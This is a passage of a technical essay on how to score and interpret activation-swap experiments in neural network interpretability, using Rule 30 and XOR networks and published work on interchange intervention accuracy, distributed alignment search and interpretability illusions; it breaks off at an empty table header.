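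Suppose the network's log odds of outputting 1 are 6 on the base input, and the rule predicts that the swap will change the output to 0. On ordinary inputs with output 0, the network's log odds are −6. We therefore expect the swap to lower the log odds by 12.

| log odds after the swap | probability of 1 | exact match | share of the expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.8% | wrong | 0% |
| 1 | 73% | wrong | 42% |
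| −0.1 | 48% | right | 51% |
| −6 | 0.2% | right | 100% |
| −18 | almost 0% | right | 200% |

Exact matching gives the first two rows the same score, although the second swap had a large effect. It also gives the last three the same score, although the first of them barely crossed the threshold and the last had an effect twice as large as any the network shows on real inputs.

Scoring partial agreement helps with the six failures of the network for A AND B. The sum that decides the answer is normally 0.55 for the base input A = 0, B = 1, and 1.05 for A = 1, B = 1, the only input whose correct answer is "true". The failed swap described earlier raised the sum to 0.95, 80% of the way from 0.55 to 1.05. The hypothesis is still false for that pair, but the network is close to one for which it would be true.

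*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) prefers the graded score for similar reasons. In its task, a model completes a sentence with one of two names, and the logit difference in favour of the right name averages about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. A swap that halved this difference would still leave odds of almost 6 to 1, so a prediction with the average difference would not flip. But an average of graded scores can also mislead. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) quotes a result from the 2023 paper in which copying a whole activation vector reduced the logit difference by 123.6% on average. A reduction of more than 100% reverses the preference, yet only 54.8% of the predictions flipped. Large reversals on some pairs must have offset weak effects on others.

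The choice among graded scores also matters, because probabilities are compressed near 0 and 1. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a probability rising from 99% to 99.9999%. The difference is less than one percentage point, and the log probability changes by only 0.01, but the answer's logit has to rise by 9.22. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), probability and logit difference gave different results for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. At the last token of the sentence's subject, when words in the input were replaced, the paper's ratio for effect strength was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. Adding random noise to the input instead gave ratios of 1.74 and 0.77.

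A divergence compares whole output distributions. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It can detect that a swap has moved probability to a third answer, which a difference between two logits would miss. This makes a divergence more useful for an automaton with several cell values than for one with binary cells, where the log odds already determine the whole distribution. But a divergence has no sign, so a swap that goes too far can get the same score as one that doesn't go far enough. It also barely responds to changes between two near-certain outputs.

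*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends computing several measures and trusting the logit difference most when they disagree. It also argues that the choice of measure matters less when confirming a definite hypothesis, because all the measures should then agree. This argument applies well to a local rule. The rule determines only the rounded value, so exact matching has to be the test of whether the network follows it. The graded score then helps distinguish a near miss from a unit that has no effect.

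Expressing a change in log odds as a fraction requires a reference for a full effect. *A Implies B* (2024) rescales the logit difference between an ordinary run and a run on the fully altered input, which is meant to keep the score between 0 and 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz similarly divide by the effect of replacing the entire input. Both methods suit tasks in which the swap should produce the source's own answer, but they fail for the crossed pairs of Rule 30. With 001 as the base and 100 as the source, both ordinary outputs are 1, so the difference between the runs is close to 0 and dividing by it is meaningless. A better reference is the network's ordinary output on a window with the base's L and the source's m, which in this example is the window 000.

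A score above 1 needs an explanation of its own, because a larger effect isn't better agreement. Arad and colleagues report two summaries for this reason. One rewards larger effects, and the best entry for GPT-2 on a sentence-completion task scored 2.43. The other measures the distance from the full model's behaviour, so 0 is best. For a local rule, the second kind is the right one. Exact matching can hide the problem completely. In an example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, replacing one learned direction moved the log odds three times as far as replacing the whole input did, and on any pair where both change the answer, IIA would count each as one success. (How training a unit's location can raise its score is a matter for the next section.)

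### Averages and worst cases

IIA is an average over pairs, so it depends on how often each pair occurs. Suppose a unit carries m correctly on seven windows but is 0 on 111, where m should be 1. Every swap with 111 as the source then fails, and every other swap succeeds. With all 64 pairs weighted equally, IIA is 56/64, or 87.5%. When only one cell in ten is 1, 111 is rare and IIA is 99.9%, even though every swap with 111 as the source still fails.

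Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, define approximate agreement by the largest distance between the two models over all allowed interventions (the worst case). They also define an average version that weights interventions by their probability. In their running example, a simplified climate model, a coarse description in terms of El Niño predicts the effects of wind on sea temperature only approximately, so requiring exact agreement would rule out useful descriptions. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) also uses the worst case, measured by the Jensen–Shannon distance, a bounded relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In contrast, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, interpret an IIA below 100% as approximate abstraction on average.

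When single pairs are scored by exact match, one failure among the 64 makes the worst-case distance as large as possible, so the unit that is wrong only on 111 gets the same score as a unit with no effect. It is more useful to compute the success rate for each source row, or for each of the 64 pairs over many surrounding contexts, and report the lowest.

However, the lowest of many rates will look bad partly by chance. Suppose every pair has a true success rate of 99% and the experimenter tests each in 20 contexts. Each pair then has an 18% chance of failing at least once, so about 12 of the 64 pairs would. Rerunning the worst pairs in new contexts before drawing a conclusion from them corrects for this.

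### Dropping pairs that the network already gets wrong

The unit that fails on 111 also makes the network's ordinary output wrong for that input, because the network computes 1 XOR 0 = 1 instead of 0. The usual filter would therefore remove the 15 pairs that contain 111. The other 49 pairs all succeed, so IIA would rise from 87.5% to 100%.

Whether discarding these pairs is legitimate depends on the claim. It is true that the network computes C OR R and then applies XOR on the windows it gets right, but false that it computes a step of Rule 30. The 15 discarded pairs also show where the error arises. Eight had failed. The other seven, with 111 as the base and another window as the source, had succeeded, which shows that the later layers handle L = 1 correctly once the unit has the right value. The fault therefore lies in how the network computes m. Applying the filter first would have removed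 both the failures and the evidence for this diagnosis.

The filter also changes the baseline. Of the seven remaining windows, two have m = 0 and five have m = 1, so 20 of the 49 pairs are informative and a unit with no effect scores 59% instead of 62.5%. The correction has to use the a0 of the filtered set. If the network makes errors, a0 should also come from its actual outputs without a swap, because a swap with no effect would leave those outputs unchanged.

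In larger tasks, keeping only the pairs where the model gets both inputs right can remove many pairs. Arad and colleagues use combinations of model and task with at least 75% accuracy. If a model were right on 75% of inputs and the experimenter paired them at random, it would get both inputs right in only about 56% of pairs. Reporting the score and the number of pairs before and after filtering would let readers judge how much of the agreement comes from the selection.

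### Error bars when pairs share inputs

If a Rule 30 network takes only three cells as input and has no randomness, the 64 swaps are every possible swap, so the score has no sampling error. Running 10,000 randomly chosen pairs and reporting 75% with a standard error of 0.4 points would give a false impression of precision, since those runs would only repeat the same 64 experiments.

Uncertainty in the score comes from whatever the experimenter sampled, such as the cells outside the window or the network's random starting weights. Suppose somebody runs all 64 pairs in each of 100 surrounding rows, for 6,400 swaps in total. If the outcomes were independent, an IIA of 75% would have a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. But if some feature of the surrounding row determines whether all 64 swaps succeed or all 64 fail, there are only 100 independent observations, and the standard error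 is 4.3 points, eight times as large. Most cases will lie between these extremes.

The usual solution is to resample whole groups. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a robotics study, has the same problem because each starting scene contributes three comparisons. A standard test that treats them as independent may give p-values that are too small, so the study relies on intervals from 20,000 resamplings of whole scenes. Tanyel and Ayvaz, whose test sets contain each pair in both directions, resample each pair together with its reverse. For a cellular automaton, the group would be the surrounding row with all its swaps.

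Language-model experiments often reuse one input in many pairs, sometimes as the base and sometimes as the source. It is safer, then, to resample the inputs and rebuild the pairs from them. Keeping each pair together with its reverse isn't enough, because different pairs can still share an input. If the claim is about a type of network rather than one particular network, each separately trained network counts as one observation, however many swaps the experimenter runs on it.

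### Causal models that cover only some inputs

A middling score can also mean that the hypothesis is right for some inputs and wrong for others. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* asks whether an analysis in which 70% of swaps succeed is mostly right or "a completely misleading explanation". In 2020, Geiger, Richardson and Potts searched for groups of examples in which every swap succeeded. The newer work allows several causal models, each covering some of the inputs, and lets the researcher choose how much failure to tolerate.

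The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, until it solved two tasks perfectly. The first was to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 inputs. One causal model adds the first two numbers and then the third. Others start with a different pair or keep one number separate. In the early layers, the researchers could locate each number separately, and by the last layers only the total remained. In the layers between, every informative model had an intermediate score, and no layer exactly matched the model that adds the first two numbers first. The second task was to evaluate logical expressions with two truth values, an AND or an OR, and up to three negations, which gives 64 inputs.

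The procedure has three steps:

1. For each causal model, test every pair of inputs in both directions, and give the pair a weight of 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
2. Starting with the inputs that have the most successful connections, add inputs to a group for as long as the average weight within the group stays above a chosen threshold.
3. Assign the largest group to its causal model, then repeat with the inputs that are left.

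Any inputs left at the end go to a trivial model, which maps the input directly to the answer without specifying intermediate values. The threshold is the required faithfulness, measured by IIA. The strength of the hypothesis is the share of inputs that a non-trivial model covers. A higher threshold tends to lower the strength, because it leaves more inputs to the trivial model, which is perfectly faithful on every input but explains nothing about how the network computes the answer.

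At layer 10 on the logic task, with a faithfulness threshold of 100%, no single causal model covered more than half of the inputs. One combination of models covered 75% and another covered 88%. Combinations also covered more inputs than single models on the addition task at thresholds between 90% and 100%. At a threshold of 80%, this advantage disappeared, and every model covered every input on the logic task.

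The Rule 30 unit that fails on 111 illustrates the trade-off. The hypothesis that it carries m is 87.5% faithful across all eight windows, or 100% faithful across the seven other than 111. The second description is better because it shows which window the hypothesis fails on.

Coverage can also be uninformative. The four windows with R = 1 all have m = 1, so swaps among them should leave the output unchanged, and with the C-only unit they all do. The hypothesis that the unit carries C OR R is therefore perfectly faithful on these windows, but the same hypothesis would be equally faithful for a unit with no effect. Agreement is also perfect on the four windows with R = 0, because C OR R equals C there. Together the two groups cover all eight windows, yet the unit doesn't carry C OR R. The method doesn't detect this because it measures faithfulness only with swaps inside a group, and all 16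 failures occur in swaps between the groups.

This is a serious concern for the logic task, which also has only two possible answers. The definition of strength doesn't require a group to contain any informative pairs, so the 75% and 88% would be easier to judge alongside the score that a unit with no effect would get in each group. It would also help if a simple property of the inputs explained the grouping. Someone can test "all windows except 111" in new contexts, but a list of inputs chosen because their swaps succeeded may only describe the results. The C-only unit needs no combination, because the causal model in which it carries C matches all 64 swaps.

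### Why the theory gives no pass mark

The general definition of approximate abstraction in Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* leaves the researcher to choose a measure of similarity between two outcomes, a probability distribution over interventions, a statistic that summarises the similarities, and a cutoff. IIA uses exact match as the similarity measure and the average as the statistic. The distribution still depends on the choice of pairs, and the theory does not determine the cutoff.

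An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how much these choices matter. A detailed model adds two whole numbers, and a coarse model adds the same numbers after each is rounded down to a multiple of ten. The coarse sum matches the rounded-down detailed sum unless the last digits carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 combinations of last digits and makes the coarse sum 10 too low. Geiger and colleagues use the average absolute error, which is 4.5. Exact matching would give 55%, and the worst-case error would be 10. Whether any of these scores is good enough depends on what the coarse sum is used for.

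Scores also don't rank networks in a sensible order. The network for A AND B has a corrected score of 1/4, even though one training step brings it into complete agreement with its hypothesis. The C-only unit gets 1/3, even though it carries the wrong quantity. *Inducing Causal Structure* suggests that a higher IIA better justifies reasoning with the causal model in place of the network. That seems fair when two units are tested on the same pairs and fail in the same kind of way, but here it would favour the C-only unit.

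A cutoff of 80% would be far too low for tasks with two outputs. On the logic task, every causal model reached it on all inputs, and in Rule 30 one of two duplicate units scores 81.25%. Even at 90%, the earlier network in which C AND R reaches the output by a second route would pass, because it fails only four of the 64 pairs and scores 93.75%. For a small table, there is no reason to accept less than 64 out of 64 as evidence of exact agreement. Where some failures are unavoidable, a defensible cutoff is fixed in advance and is higher than every listed rival's score on the same pairs.

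Even a perfect score may not identify a single algorithm or location. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then tried every subset of its neurons as a possible location for the intermediate values of two algorithms. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 100%, each at several locations.

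## Choosing what to swap, and how a wrong choice can score well

The result of a swap depends on which numbers the experimenter overwrites. In a trained network, nobody knows in advance where m is, and there may be no neuron that encodes only m. Overwriting too few numbers can make the test reject a true hypothesis, while overwriting too many swaps other quantities along with m. If a flexible search chose the numbers, the swap may pass every test even though those numbers play no part in the network's ordinary runs.

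### From one neuron to a whole vector

In the hand-built network, the neuron for m subtracts h2 = ReLU(C + R − 1) from h1 = ReLU(C + R). Suppose an experimenter swaps only h1, with 000 as the base and 011 as the source.

| | source 011 | base 000 | base after swapping h1 | base after swapping h1 and h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| h2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| m | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

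No window makes m equal to 2. When m is 2 and L = 0, the network outputs 0, as shown earlier, but the rule predicts 1. With 100 as the base, the output would be −1, which rounds to 0 and happens to match the prediction. Swapping h1 alone gives the predicted output on 50 of the 64 pairs (78%), slightly more than swapping a unit that carries only C. Swapping h1 and h2 together gives the predicted output on all 64.

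A failure with one neuron is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis, because other neurons may hold the rest of the value. Success with one neuron is stronger evidence, since a single number has little room to encode L as well as m. A layer of 100 neurons has about 10^30 possible groups, so nobody can try them all, and the best score out of many attempts is partly luck.

In a transformer, an attention head's output is a natural group to swap. A head that attends to C and R and puts nearly all its weight on any 1 there would output C OR R by itself, so swapping its output should pass. A head that only copies R would fail, although the network may well compute C OR R one step later. A function can also be split across several heads. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, describes four heads in two neighbouring layers of GPT-2 that together keep the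 model from repeating a name, so swapping one head would transfer only part of the signal.

Swapping a whole activation vector has the opposite fault. In the second layer of the hand-built network, copying the whole vector brings over L as well as m, so the network gives the source's answer and agrees on only 32 of the 64 pairs. In a transformer, the contents of the vector at a cell's position also change with depth. The vector holds only C at the start and may hold the finished answer at the end. Swapping all of it would pass the test only at a layer where it holds information about C and R but not L.

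For still larger units, the result is fixed in advance. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for inputs of equal length, copying every position of one layer has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. Copying the last vector before the output also has this effect. Such swaps can check the code but can't test a hypothesis about C OR R.

### Duplicate units

With two copies of m joined by OR, swapping either copy alone gives the predicted output on 52 of the 64 pairs. If there are instead three copies, and the next layer takes their majority before computing the XOR with L, swapping one copy never changes the majority. The prediction then holds on only 40 pairs, as it would for a unit that has no effect on the output. The hypothesis is still true of this network, and swapping any two copies together gives the predicted output on all 64 pairs.

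An experimenter who finds no effect should therefore try a larger unit before rejecting the hypothesis. A probe can suggest candidates, because m can be decoded from each copy. For their simplest kind of alignment in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues use a search that adds one neuron at a time. Such a search could miss the copies, because adding the first one brings no improvement. But anyone who claims that a second copy caused the failure has to find it and show that swapping both copies together passes the test.

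This problem also occurs in language models, though it is less clear-cut. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* cites 2023 work by McGrath and colleagues on backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when researchers disable another component. The disabled component then looks unimportant even though the model normally uses it. The paper also notes that three components together may flip a prediction that none of them flips alone.

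### Distributed alignment search

A network can also mix two quantities across the same neurons. Suppose the second layer of the Rule 30 network holds two weighted sums, without ReLU, in place of L and m:

a = 0.8L + 0.6m

b = −0.6L + 0.8m

Later layers can still recover L as 0.8a − 0.6b and m as 0.6a + 0.8b and then compute the output as before, but no single neuron holds m. With 001 as the base and 100 as the source, the rule predicts 0. The results for each choice of unit are as follows.

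| unit | a | b | recovered L | recovered m | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neuron a | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 1.12 | 0.72, rounds to 1 |
| neuron b | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.84 | −0.12 | 0.72, rounds to 1 |
| both neurons | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| the direction (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the direction works. To swap along a direction v of length 1, the experimenter changes the base vector by the difference between source and base in that direction and leaves everything at right angles to it alone:

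new vector = base vector + (v · source vector − v · base vector) × v

Here v · source is 0 and v · base is 1, so the new vector is (0.6, 0.8) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0, 0).

In this example, whoever chose the weights knows the direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments*, learns the direction instead.

1. Choose a layer, a position and the number of coordinates to swap, and start with a random rotation.
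2. Run the network on the base and the source and rotate both activation vectors.
3. Overwrite the chosen coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
4. Rotate the result back, put it into the base run and let the later layers finish.
5. Compare the output with the causal model's prediction, adjust the rotation to make that prediction more probable, and repeat with other pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed.

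The goal is a high IIA, but a count of matches provides no useful gradient for adjusting the rotation. Training instead minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the predicted output.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for rotation with a two-neuron network for AND that answers all four inputs correctly but fails tests that swap single neurons. Rotating its activations back by 20 degrees separates the two inputs perfectly. They then used DAS to reach an IIA of 100% both on a network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation and, for the relation between two words, on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. But the subspace they swapped in the language model turned out to contain the identities of the two words, not the relation between them. They could not split the equality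 relations in the object-pair network into identities in the same way.

Rule 30 allows the same confusion. A pair of directions that holds C and R separately passes all 64 swap tests for m, which is C OR R, because the later layers can compute the OR from the swapped values. Swapping one direction at a time reveals the difference, since the output then responds to C alone or to R alone. DAS can also choose wrongly if the base and source in every training pair have the same L. Copying the whole vector then gives the correct output every time, so nothing in the training discourages DAS from including L.

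### Held-out windows and control hypotheses

Training selects the rotation for its agreement with the causal model, so high agreement on the training pairs is expected. Training can use fewer than the eight windows of Rule 30, but the final test needs all of them. Suppose the training uses only the six windows in which C and R are not both 1. Since h2 is 0 on all six, h1 alone agrees with the causal model on all 36 pairs and looks as good as h1 − h2. But h1 agrees on only 14 of the 28 pairs that include 011 or 111.

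This failure refutes the chosen direction, not the hypothesis, because no search limited to those six windows could have learned to subtract h2. A fairer test leaves out 111 but keeps 011, which has the same C and R. A direction that really carries m should then work for 111 without further training.

A control hypothesis measures how well the search can score when there is nothing to find. The experimenter repeats the search, with the same number of coordinates and attempts, for an intermediate value that the network supposedly doesn't compute. The earlier alternative p = L XOR C is suitable because its causal model gives the right ordinary outputs. A model with wrong ordinary outputs would fail even when base and source are the same, so it would be useless for comparison. In the second layer of the hand-built network, p must fail, since 001 and 010 produce the same activations there but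 different values of p. If p passed at the same layer as m in a trained network, the success of m would mean little. A second control is to run the whole search on an untrained network.

### PLOT

DAS must train a separate rotation at every layer and position under consideration. *PLOT* reduces this work by comparing how swaps change the output before training any rotations. It builds an effect signature for each variable of the causal model and for each candidate unit in the network. A variable's signature lists the output changes that the causal model predicts over a set of pairs, and a unit's signature lists the changes that swapping the unit causes in the network's output.

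The three Rule 30 pairs from the earlier comparison of rivals are a small example. They are base 011 with source 100, base 010 with source 101, and base 010 with source 111. Rule 30 outputs 1 for every base.

| the unit carries | change in output on the three pairs | squared distance from the signature of m |
|---|---|---|
| C OR R | −1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| nothing that the network uses | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| C alone | 0, −1, 0 | 2 |
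| C XOR R | 0, 0, −1 | 2 |
| L alone | −1, −1, −1 | 2 |
| the finished output | 0, −1, −1 | 3 |

*PLOT* then matches all variables to all units at once by optimal transport, which moves weight from variables to units so that the total of weight times squared distance between signatures is as small as possible. The weight moved from a variable to a unit measures how well they match. In the standard form, every unit must receive its share, so a single variable such as m would match all units equally, whatever their signatures. To avoid this, the experimenter must either include other variables or use the paper's "unbalanced" form, which lets irrelevant units go nearly unmatched.

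The remaining steps use fresh pairs, with one set to choose how many of the best-matching units to combine and how strongly to change them, and another to measure the final IIA. The search can also start by choosing layers or word positions and then look inside them. On a multiple-choice task with Gemma-2-2B, the units found without any learned rotation came within 3.5 percentage points of DAS. When the method was used only to choose where to run DAS, accuracy was comparable to that of a full DAS search, and the running time was about a twentieth as long (between a quarter and a third as long on binary addition).

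For Rule 30, the adjustable strength means that the final operation may not be a true swap. If h1 and h2 each have a weight of one half, a strength of 2 copies both values exactly, but any other strength mixes base and source. The coarse stage can also discard the right layer, because a layer that holds both L and m has the signature of the finished output, which is the furthest from m in the table. It would be safer to use pairs with the same L in the coarse stage, since the whole layer then matches m exactly, and to add the other pairs afterwards.

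### Directions that work through inactive pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows how a direction can pass the test for the wrong reason. Its smallest example is a network with three neurons that copies its input x to its output. The neurons have activations x, 0 and x, and the output gives them weights of 0, 2 and 1. Swapping the first neuron's activation doesn't change the output because its weight is 0, and swapping the second's doesn't either because its activation is always 0, so only the third seems to matter.

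Swapping along the direction that mixes the first two neurons equally, with 1 as the base and 5 as the source, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been changed to 5. The swap uses variation in the first neuron, which doesn't affect the output, to change the second neuron, which does affect the output but doesn't vary with the input. The paper calls the first neuron causally disconnected and the second dormant.

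The lookup network for Rule 30 can have the same weakness, and then even a perfect score is misleading. Suppose a layer after its eight row neurons contains the finished answer and two other neurons, e and d. Neuron e holds m, computed from the row neurons, but has no outgoing connections. Neuron d is always 0, though later layers would flip the answer if it were anything else. Swapping along the equal mixture of e and d sets d to half the difference between m in the source and m in the base. This value is nonzero on exactly the 24 informative pairs, so the output flips on those and stays the same on the other 40.

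That is 64 out of 64, which meets the definition of exact agreement for that direction. But in ordinary runs the network never uses C OR R, and gets every answer by recognising the row instead. The misfit shows up in a larger swap, where replacing e and d completely has no effect because d is 0 in both runs.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda found a similar pattern in GPT-2 when it had to complete a sentence with the right name out of two. They trained a single direction in one layer's non-attention neurons and measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name.

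| unit | average reduction in preference | predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| whole block | −8% | 0.0% |
| learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| direction learned in the main activation vector | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping along the direction in the block changes the output, although swapping the whole block does not. If the part that later weights ignore is removed, this direction loses most of its effect, while the direction in the main vector keeps most of its own. The authors expect such misleading directions to be common because at least three quarters of the dimensions in each of these blocks have no direct influence on later computation.

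In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They think such directions are facts about how networks represent information, and that a good method should find them. They also think a flip rate of at most 4.2% means the method failed to find anything, since GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time and their own work on the language model Alpaca reached an IIA of around 85%. That is a fair reply about these GPT-2 results, and 4.2% would be unacceptable for a local rule too. But a high score doesn't remove the problem, as the modified lookup network shows.

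Their main technical argument is that removing the disconnected part makes the test reject even good directions. In the three-neuron example, they remove that part from the third neuron's direction, which carries the signal. The swap from 1 to 5 then gives only 1.8, so the direction seems to lose 80% of its effect.

This figure depends on leaving the remaining direction at its shortened length. The formula for a swap requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling the remaining direction to that length gives 5, with no loss. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code rescales, and they expect rescaling to make the loss larger, but with these weights it removes the loss. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because the output weights of a network with one output respond to only one direction. The test therefore can't distinguish good directions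 from bad ones in this example, though it can in GPT-2, where the block has many outputs.

The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest. Makelov, Lange and Nanda concede that rotating the three neurons can make the misleading direction the faithful one, so the distinction between the two is artificial in such a small network. The remaining dispute depends on what is being claimed. The direction works for controlling the output, but a pathway that is inactive on every window is no evidence that the network normally computes C OR R.

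Training can make the problem worse. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the effects of swapping a vector's perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of swapping the whole vector. In the three-neuron example, they add up exactly. Swapping the misleading direction changes the output by 4, swapping the direction perpendicular to it within the same two neurons changes it by −4, and swapping the third neuron changes it by 4, for a total of 4. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole vector only if the remaining parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction.

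The usual DAS training rewards any increase in the probability of the predicted answer, so it favours parts of this kind. In six small language models, swapping along the learned direction at the last vector before the output moved the log odds 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training DAS to match the size of the real effect removed most of the excess.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned direction with a swap of the whole vector at the same place. For Rule 30, this comparison works only when base and source have the same L. In a crossed pair, where both L and m differ, copying them together leaves the output unchanged, while copying m alone should flip it, so a correct direction for m should have a larger effect than the whole-vector swap.

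### Activations outside the normal range

The h1-only swap and the misleading directions both put the network into a state that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping single coordinates normally does this. For example, if a network's natural activations fill a disc, combining the horizontal coordinate of one point with the vertical coordinate of another can give a point outside the disc. Among solid shapes, only a box with its sides parallel to the axes avoids this.

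The four combinations of L and m in the hand-built network are the corners of such a box. The natural values of (h1, h2) are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), but swapping h1 can give (2, 0), which no input produces. The value taken from the source is always one that an input can produce, but the combined vector may not be, although Wu and colleagues write that swaps stay by construction within the activations that inputs can produce. In the three-neuron example, every input gives activations of the form (x, 0, x), but the swap gives (3, 2, 1).

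Moving a vector outside its normal range isn't always harmful. If later computation doesn't depend on the difference, or depends only on the sign of a value that keeps its sign, the output is the same as it would have been within the range. One of the two kinds of case that Grant and colleagues count as harmful is when the altered vector activates a neuron that is silent on all natural inputs. In their example, three neurons feed a score that is positive for class A and 0 for class B. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the class B inputs makes the score positive, but only through a neuron that neither class normally activates.

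In the other, the change breaks the output only in some contexts. The h1-only swap does this, since m = 2 gives the right rounded output when L is 1 but the wrong one when L is 0. Grant and colleagues point out that nobody can try every context in a large network, and suggest reporting how far swapped vectors differ from natural ones.

They also change DAS training to penalise the distance between each swapped vector and an average of natural vectors that have the intended values of all variables. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on this penalty alone reduced their measure of departure from 0.032 to 0.007 while IIA stayed above 99%, and the resulting alignments transferred better to classes left out of training. They caution that a swap with a smaller departure may still activate a silent pathway.

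With eight windows, an experimenter can compare each swapped state directly with a natural one. For base 001 and source 100, the natural state is that of 000. The comparison exposes the modified lookup network, because d is 0 on every window but −0.5 after the swap.

### Alignment maps with too much freedom

DAS permits only rotations, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. A more flexible map might find values that a network stores nonlinearly. But Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map is unrestricted, any causal model fits any network that solves the task. They assume that the number of possible inputs is countable, that each layer keeps all inputs distinguishable and can still lead to every output, and that the causal model's steps fit the order of the layers.

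The unmodified lookup network shows how this can happen. Its middle layer has eight natural activation vectors, and an invertible map can describe each by two coordinates, m and the name of the window. Only eight of the 16 combinations of these coordinates occur naturally. For example, "window 001 with m = 0" never occurs, so we can choose the map to send it to any vector that makes the output 0. If we fill in the other seven missing combinations the same way, all 64 swaps pass because of how we chose the map, rather than because of what the network computes.

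Sutter and colleagues used small invertible neural networks as maps. On the equality task, these flexible maps did almost perfectly in all three layers, while rotations did less well in the last one. The flexible maps reached over 80% even on networks with random weights. On a name-completion task, they reached 100% on untrained Pythia language models, which can't do the task at all. One Pythia model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly at every step. Rotations came close only once the model was fully trained.

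The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data, and the authors describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting. Overfitting doesn't explain the experimental results, though, because the authors measured IIA on held-out test examples. Those examples did not reveal the problem, but a comparison with an untrained network did.

A control hypothesis can score low because the search is limited, so its low score is only limited evidence that the search can't fit everything. In the equality task, a causal model that simply stores the first input stayed near 50% with every map, but further experiments suggested that the network did retain that input and that the map was too small to use it. The strongest protection is a layer that has discarded information, though trained networks rarely discard it as cleanly as the hand-built network does.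 The hand-built network's second layer gives 001 and 010 the same activations, so no map can make p = L XOR C pass there.

Restricting the search to rotations is therefore a substantive assumption about how networks store values. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, but it cites small recurrent networks that store sequences this way. Networks trained on local rules are often small, so if DAS fails to find m in one of them, m may be either absent or stored non-linearly.

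### How many explanations can pass

Even without learned directions, many explanations can pass. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 ways to build XOR from AND, OR and negation. They tested two of these with swaps in their small XOR network and found 159 perfect alignments in total, excluding any that were part of a larger one.

They also tried the reverse approach, deleting parts of the network and keeping every remainder that still computed XOR. This produced 85 circuits, and the neurons in each could be consistently read as logic gates in an average of 536 ways, or 45,543 in total. Of the two results, only the 159 alignments are evidence against swaps, because each had an IIA of 100%. The researchers checked the logic-gate readings only against ordinary runs of the circuits, without swaps.

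As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of perfect alignments, at least up to four gates, presumably because it left fewer neurons free.

Only some of the conflicts between these alignments are troubling. In the hand-built Rule 30 network, m is present in the pair h1 and h2 and again in the second layer, and both alignments describe the same computation at successive stages. If a network takes a majority vote over three copies of m, swapping any two copies passes the test, and so does swapping all three. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm at different places as incompatible explanations, which is stricter than most purposes require. Two different algorithms that both fit perfectly are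 harder to dismiss. XOR has only four inputs, which give 16 pairs. The 64 pairs of Rule 30 would exclude more rivals, but adding pairs can't separate causal models whose predictions all agree.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that any explanation that passes is good enough for predicting or controlling the network, but that understanding how it works requires further criteria. They doubt that simplicity alone would single out one explanation. For Rule 30, a perfect score supports the claim that a unit can play the role of m in a causal model of the rule. The stronger claim that the network computes C OR R in that unit also requires that rival causal models fail at the same place under the same search, and that the swapped states resemble states that real windows produce.

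## Experiments on networks that update a state step by step

When a network imitates a finite-state machine, a swap can support the claim that some unit stores the current state, or the stronger claim that the network gets the next state by applying the rule to that stored value. A network can store the state without using it this way, and the published experiments differ mainly in which claim they test.

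Extending the earlier parity swap by one symbol shows the difference. The base is 1, 0, 1, 1, and the source begins with 1, 1. After two symbols, the experimenter copies the activation that determines the current answer from the source into the base. One network keeps a state and updates it with each symbol, while another recounts the 1s from the beginning at every position.

| | after symbol 2 | after symbol 3 | after symbol 4 |
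|---|---|---|---|
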